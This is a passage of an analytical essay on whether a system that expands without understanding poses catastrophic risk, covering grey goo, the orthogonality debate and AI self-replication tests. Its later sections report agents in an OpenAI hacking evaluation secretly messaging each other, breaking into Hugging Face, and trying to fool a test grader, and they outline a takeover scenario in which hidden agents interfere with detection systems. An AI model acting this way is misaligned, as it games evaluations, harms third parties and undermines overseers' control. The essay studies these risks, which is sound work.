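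By 2004 Drexler was trying to calm the fears he had helped to create. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology accepted that runaway replicators are possible in principle but argued that manufacturers have no use for them. Drexler (2004) summed up the message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that systems which don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient. A small factory can make the parts for another factory, so production can still double repeatedly. But the factory stays in place and depends on people for purified materials, power and instructions. To turn it into grey goo, somebody would have to add the ability to move, find food and digest it, and none of these would make it better at manufacturing.

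This is a good argument against an industrial accident but a much weaker one against sabotage, since a saboteur might want the very features that a manufacturer would leave out. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the change of approach was largely political. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, he said that self-copying machines would still be needed to defend against malicious ones. Freitas preferred defenders that can't copy themselves and are built and put in place in advance. His plan avoids adding a second kind of replicator, but it depends on having made enough defenders, whereas Kurzweil's could multiply to match the attack.

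Nobody has built either kind. General-purpose atom-by-atom manufacturing doesn't exist, and some researchers, including the chemist Richard Smalley, have doubted that it is possible. The figures for grey goo are therefore calculations about hypothetical machines, unlike the measurements of Slammer or the records of Knight's trades.

### One niche at a time

Cyanobacteria, Slammer and Knight's software each exploited one niche, a set of conditions it had been fitted to. Selection fitted cyanobacteria to light and water, Slammer's author fitted it to one flaw in one product, and Knight's programmers had fitted their old function to a market that would accept its orders. These cases suggest that such a process stops when it reaches the limits of its niche, as Slammer did when it ran out of vulnerable machines, or when somebody changes the conditions, as Knight did when it finally cut off the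 orders.

If the pattern holds, the size of the niche matters more than the speed of growth. The slowest of the three processes had by far the largest effect, because its niche covered much of the planet and nobody was there to change the conditions. A fast process in a small niche ends quickly, although people may not have time to limit the damage.

The pattern is easy to confirm after the fact, because anything a process consumed can be called its niche. A fair test has to identify the niche in advance. This was possible with Slammer, because anyone who knew about the flaw could have listed the kinds of computer at risk. An omnivorous replicator's niche would be every living thing, so it would fit the pattern and still destroy the biosphere. The same test applies to AI systems that copy themselves, but their niche may be harder to define.

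A process can also do damage well outside its niche. Cyanobacteria poisoned microbes they did not eat, Slammer disconnected computers it could not infect, and Knight's orders moved the prices other investors paid. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing what else depends on the things a process uses up or disturbs.

An unthinking process could escape its original niche mainly by adapting. Neither Slammer nor Knight's software could adapt, so one repair or one disconnected server would have worked for good. Bacteria can escape, but only if some of them already have a useful difference, or acquire one by chance, before the new conditions kill them all. Defenders who change the conditions suddenly and completely may leave no survivors to adapt, while a slow or partial change gives selection time to work. Doctors often treat tuberculosis with several antibiotics at once because a bacterium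 that happens to resist one will probably still die from the others.

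## Whether expansion without understanding is a coherent catastrophic risk

A computer worm can spread without a model of anything, but when people who worry about AI describe a system that expands without understanding, they often mean one that doesn't understand what is worth doing. Their standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole Earth into them, including the people. To do this, it would have to predict what people will do, overcome their resistance and run an enormous industry. It would understand the world better than anyone, but it wouldn't understand that paperclips aren't worth killing everyone for.

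"Understanding" therefore has two meanings in this debate:

- Predictive understanding is a model of the world that is good enough to predict events and make plans.
- Evaluative understanding is a grasp of which goals are worth having.

The table shows what each of the main arguments assumes about the system.

| Argument | Predictive understanding | Evaluative understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents will seek resources, whatever their goals | Has it | Need not have it |
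| A paperclip maximiser would destroy humanity | Has it | Lacks it, or ignores it |
| A superintelligence would give up such a goal | Has it | Acquires it and acts on it |
| A system could expand catastrophically by speed and resources alone | Lacks most of it | Lacks it |

Only the argument in the last row is about replacing intelligence with speed or resources. But a well-known objection to the paperclip story also affects that argument.

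### One word, two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the usual case for an AI catastrophe like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, one that could end in human extinction.

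They think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, a mind like ours with more ability, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow. Similarly, feathers are light and nothing light is dark, but that doesn't prove that no feather is dark.

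The obvious fix is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both meanings. If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the second, because humans can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that there are better things to do, and a far more intelligent machine could presumably do the same. They doubt the first premise if both are about instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go far better than any human already exist, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

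Müller and Cannon include the ability to judge goals in "general intelligence", whereas the definition used so far covers only the ability to reach goals across many kinds of problem. They would call that ability a very broad instrumental intelligence, and they doubt that anything so broad could fail to question its own goals. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI expect the program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never go on to realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them.

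The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that the program could consider the thought about promises but would reject it as false. If its only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", and keeping promises often doesn't. A more intelligent program would be less likely to get this wrong, just as a more intelligent person is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

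Häggström thinks a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal too. If it considered switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems, it would have to decide by its only standard, the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its goal. He describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and orders it to make the switch. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

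This exception limits the orthogonality thesis slightly. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in any environment, from a weak version, in which nearly every such combination is possible in at least one environment. The captured maximiser is a counterexample only to the strong version.

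Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed goal of this kind. The argument would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. The objective moral truth might also be bad for humanity. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure, in which case a moral superintelligence might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

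The second of these conditions is much easier to accept than the third. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, argues that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as we can understand what motivates a stranger without wanting the same things.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports Müller and Cannon with an argument from biology. It calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence completely from values, whereas in living things the two evolved together. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that any mind becomes intelligent first and gets its goals afterwards. But a tapeworm's needs also shaped what it can sense and do, so the argument doesn't show that a mind's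 goals will be good for anyone else.

So Häggström seems to have the better argument about evaluative understanding, as long as he claims only that a superintelligence with a terrible goal is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay, objects that people often defend this modest claim and then argue as though they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

Müller and Cannon's point about the Go board is harder to answer. They ask how a program that only optimises its play could come to pursue anything outside the game. Omohundro described a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would improve its play. To work this out, it has to look beyond chess moves to the wider situation, or "frame". Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to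 keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Häggström's reply assumes a machine that can already do what the general does. A system that expands without predictive understanding can't, so we need a separate argument for fearing it.

### Four premises

The argument could go like this:

1. The system gains from expanding.
2. Each gain makes the next one easier.
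3. The system's skills are enough for every obstacle on the way.
4. It expands faster than defenders can respond.

If all four conditions hold for long enough, the system will grow until it does catastrophic damage, meaning damage that is very large and lasting but does not necessarily end humanity.

Neither of the first two premises requires much understanding. Training or selection can favour expansion in a system that doesn't understand why expansion helps, and anything that copies itself satisfies the second premise until it runs short of material. The fourth depends mostly on speed, and machines are fast. The third is the difficult one, because the system needs the right skill every time.

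Suppose a system has to get past 20 different obstacles and has a 90% chance of having the skill for each one. If these chances are independent, it has only about a 12% chance of getting past all 20. Extra copies don't improve those odds on the same route, because identical copies all lack the same skills. They may help if there are many routes, since a copy that can't get into one place may get into another. But defenders can add obstacles as soon as they see what the system is doing.

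If the obstacles are varied and the defenders adapt, a system that overcomes them all has general intelligence by definition, so it isn't expanding without understanding. If it can't overcome them, it stays in its niche, as the worm did. Either way, the danger people worried about seems to disappear.

Natural selection is a partial exception to the dilemma. It has no foresight, yet it has produced organisms that overcome an enormous variety of obstacles, though slowly. A program that relied on random changes to its own code would mostly produce copies that don't run, and people defending against it could make deliberate changes before a useful one appeared in the program. The program would adapt much faster if something intelligent proposed the changes, but then it would no longer lack understanding.

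### A very large niche

A system without broad ability can beat an opponent who adapts, contrary to what the dilemma assumes. A chess engine can do nothing except play chess, yet it can beat a grandmaster who tries everything he knows. If breaking into computers were also a single skill, a system could have that skill and hardly any other. Its niche would then be nearly every computer on a network. When someone repaired the software, the system would search for a way around the repair, as a chess engine searches for a reply to a move.

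Such an uneven set of abilities is quite plausible. MIRI expects even general AI systems to specialise in some fields and neglect others, and leaves open whether a system that keeps getting better at programming would also get better at physics or dealing with people. Computers are also much more alike than living things, since millions of them run the same few operating systems. One flaw in a popular program can expose a large part of the world's computers to attack, whereas a machine that eats the biosphere would have to digest thousands of different materials.

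But people can do things that aren't moves in the game. A grandmaster can't turn off the engine during a match, but the owner of an infected computer can unplug it, restore it from an offline backup or replace it. To prevent this, the system would have to anticipate it and influence people or machinery outside the network, which requires the wider frame that Müller and Cannon described.

These skills also make a system larger, which limits where it can run. The Slammer worm was tiny and could run on any computer with the right flaw. With current methods, an AI system that can find new flaws for itself is vastly bigger, and the most capable ones need groups of expensive specialised chips. There are far fewer machines like that than ordinary computers, and their owners monitor how they are used. A capable system could keep its main copy on a few powerful machines and control many ordinary ones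 from there, but defenders would then have far fewer machines to target.

### Borrowed skills and early damage

A system could also get the skills it lacks by using other people's software, paying people, or sending its questions to a more capable AI model. A weak system has trouble choosing and supervising a capable adviser, but it needs less judgement to use a program whose success is easy to check, such as one that opens a lock.

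If this works, the system and its helpers together have enough understanding, even though the part that drives the expansion has very little. The dilemma still holds, because the combination is generally intelligent, but the combination could still harm people. However, somebody else controls the borrowed part. An AI company can close an account, and a hired expert can find out who is paying her and go to the police. Unless the system obtained its own copy of a capable model, it would depend on suppliers whom it doesn't understand well enough to deceive for long.

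Both of these replies are meant to defend the third premise as it stands, but a weaker version is easier to defend. A system can do great harm without overcoming every obstacle, as long as it overcomes enough of them to reach something that many people depend on. Suppose a program uses one flaw to enter a tenth of the world's computers and can't get any further. If that tenth includes computers at hospitals, power companies and banks, the program has already spread far enough to cause a disaster. Owners may also hesitate to disconnect machines that keep patients alive or process wages, which would give the program more time.

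This seems to be the best reply to the dilemma, but it supports a more modest conclusion. Once a process has stalled, people can study it, remove it and start to rebuild. The damage would be catastrophic only if the losses were irreversible, for example because many people died before the power came back. It's much harder to see how a stalled process could kill everyone or keep humanity from ever recovering. Müller and Cannon reach a similar position. They reject the argument for existential risk but accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this may amount to a catastrophic risk.

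### Growing inwards and growing outwards

A system that expands without becoming more able might even be worse for bystanders than one that improves itself. Hutter compares two ways a virtual society of programs could grow. In an inward explosion, the society turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, up to the limit that physics allows. In an outward explosion, it turns more and more matter into computers that are no more efficient than before.

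Suppose the society starts in a data centre that uses one gigawatt of power. If it gets 30,000 times more computing power from better chips alone, it still uses one gigawatt. If it gets the same increase by adding more of the same chips, it needs 30,000 gigawatts, which is roughly one and a half times the rate at which humanity now uses energy of every kind.

In the inward case, outsiders would soon be unable to follow what was happening. Hutter thinks it might come to look like an interesting physical phenomenon, such as a black hole seen from a safe distance. In the outward case, outsiders would have to compete with the programs for resources. He expects them to lose and flee, but not fast enough, because only the speed of light limits how fast the programs could spread. An inward explosion ends when the computers can't get any better, whereas an outward one continues until no matter is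 left within reach.

So people can lose everything to something that isn't getting any cleverer, because it uses the things they need. However, Hutter's programs are already intelligent at the start, and he expects outsiders to lose because their minds are inferior. He uses "fixed efficiency" to mean that each kilogram of computer does the same amount of calculation as before, which doesn't measure how much the programs understand. His contrast shows that an outward explosion doesn't need growing ability once it is under way, but not that a system with little ability could start one or win the competition.

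The inward explosion may also be less safe than it sounds. A society that became much more capable inside a sealed building might find a way to influence the people outside, as Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner does. It might also want more matter once it had made the best use of what it had. Hutter notes that real computing is growing both inward and outward, since people keep building faster computers and more of them.

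### Can AI systems copy themselves?

To grow outwards without human help, an AI system would have to get its own copies running on new machines. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, describes tests of the skills this would take. The tests cover four stages:

- obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
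- obtaining computing power
- getting a copy running on it
- keeping the copy running

In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well on early tasks in the process, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power, but struggled to start copies and keep them running.

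AISI judged that these models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. AISI also had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself without being told to. The models are more than a year old, though, and later ones may well do better at the stages these models failed.

A rough calculation shows why even a modest success rate could matter. If a system had a 60% chance at each of the four stages and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. That would be reassuring if each system had only one attempt. But if each copy could make eight attempts before anyone shut it down, it would leave slightly more than one new copy on average, and the population would grow, like the neutrons in Fermi's pile. However, the attempts would have to go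 unnoticed, and seven failures for every success would give defenders many clues.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is better evidence of what AI systems do when nobody has asked them to expand. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

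OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into its systems.

The agents apparently wanted to learn how the test was marked. Within hours, they had worked out how to get the right answer to any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read a research paper about the test and concluded that an automatic marker would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the marker, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's computers.

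As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the kind of check the agents imagined, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. During the period METR studied, they never found a general way to fool this imagined marker. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

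Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, adds in a short summary that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. He attributes most of the activity to an unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, on questions and dates they had agreed with the company. They had about 1,300 very long records to analyse, so they relied on AI agents for much of the work. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their warning that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". The investigators also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the account of why the agents under investigation acted as they did.

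### What the agents understood

A group of programs broke into a company to solve a problem that didn't exist. Their mistake required some understanding, because they had to form a theory about a marker, even if a false one. A worm could not have made that mistake, so the incident only superficially resembles expansion without understanding.

The agents had a good deal of predictive understanding. They divided up the work, warned each other about risks and agreed on ways to object to a plan. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that agent then organised hundreds of others. One agent dropped a risky scheme after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its own task in more than 20%. METR thinks the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have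 done, even over a long run, though it is unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The agents could also be very foolish. One announced a fairly serious step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as permission. Others broke their own machines in experiments. Overall, the agents seem to have had a lot of technical skill, uneven judgement and one important false belief.

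The agents got past varied obstacles because they had fairly general ability, at least with computers, so their case doesn't show that speed and numbers can replace understanding. It does support two of the replies to the dilemma. The agents borrowed skills from each other, so hundreds could soon use what one had discovered. They also did real damage to another company without reaching their goal.

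But the group of agents grew because agents that were already running found the message board and joined in, not because they copied themselves. OpenAI had launched every one of them, on computers it was paying for. The incident shows how quickly AI systems can recruit each other and gain access to other people's machines. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep themselves running if nobody supplied the hardware.

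The incident also bears on Müller and Cannon's claim that a sufficiently general mind would reconsider a bad goal. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum discussion of the report, quotes the reasoning of an agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

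That looks more like Häggström's view, in which a system can recognise a moral objection and still carry on. But the agents were far from superintelligent, and their comments on ethics may only show that they had learned from human writing what people say in such situations. Müller and Cannon could reply that a wiser system would have acted on the objection, as one agent did.

Not all of the investigators treated the incident as a case of unintelligent machines. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. The group could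 interfere with the systems meant to detect it, draw in newer models as the company trained them, and gradually gain control of the company's work.

"More than halfway" isn't a measurement, and the remaining part may be the hardest. One reader asked how the agents would take over, and doubted that most of the possible ways would be open to them within six months. Another suggested a simpler description, in which the system tries very hard to finish its task, and sending messages and hiding information happen to help. This is compatible with Cotra's fear, since a takeover could also help the system finish a task.

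In her scenario, the hidden group becomes dangerous because each new model it draws in is more capable than the last, so this is not a case of expansion without understanding. The group gets both that capability and its chips from the company, which could withhold them if its staff noticed in time.
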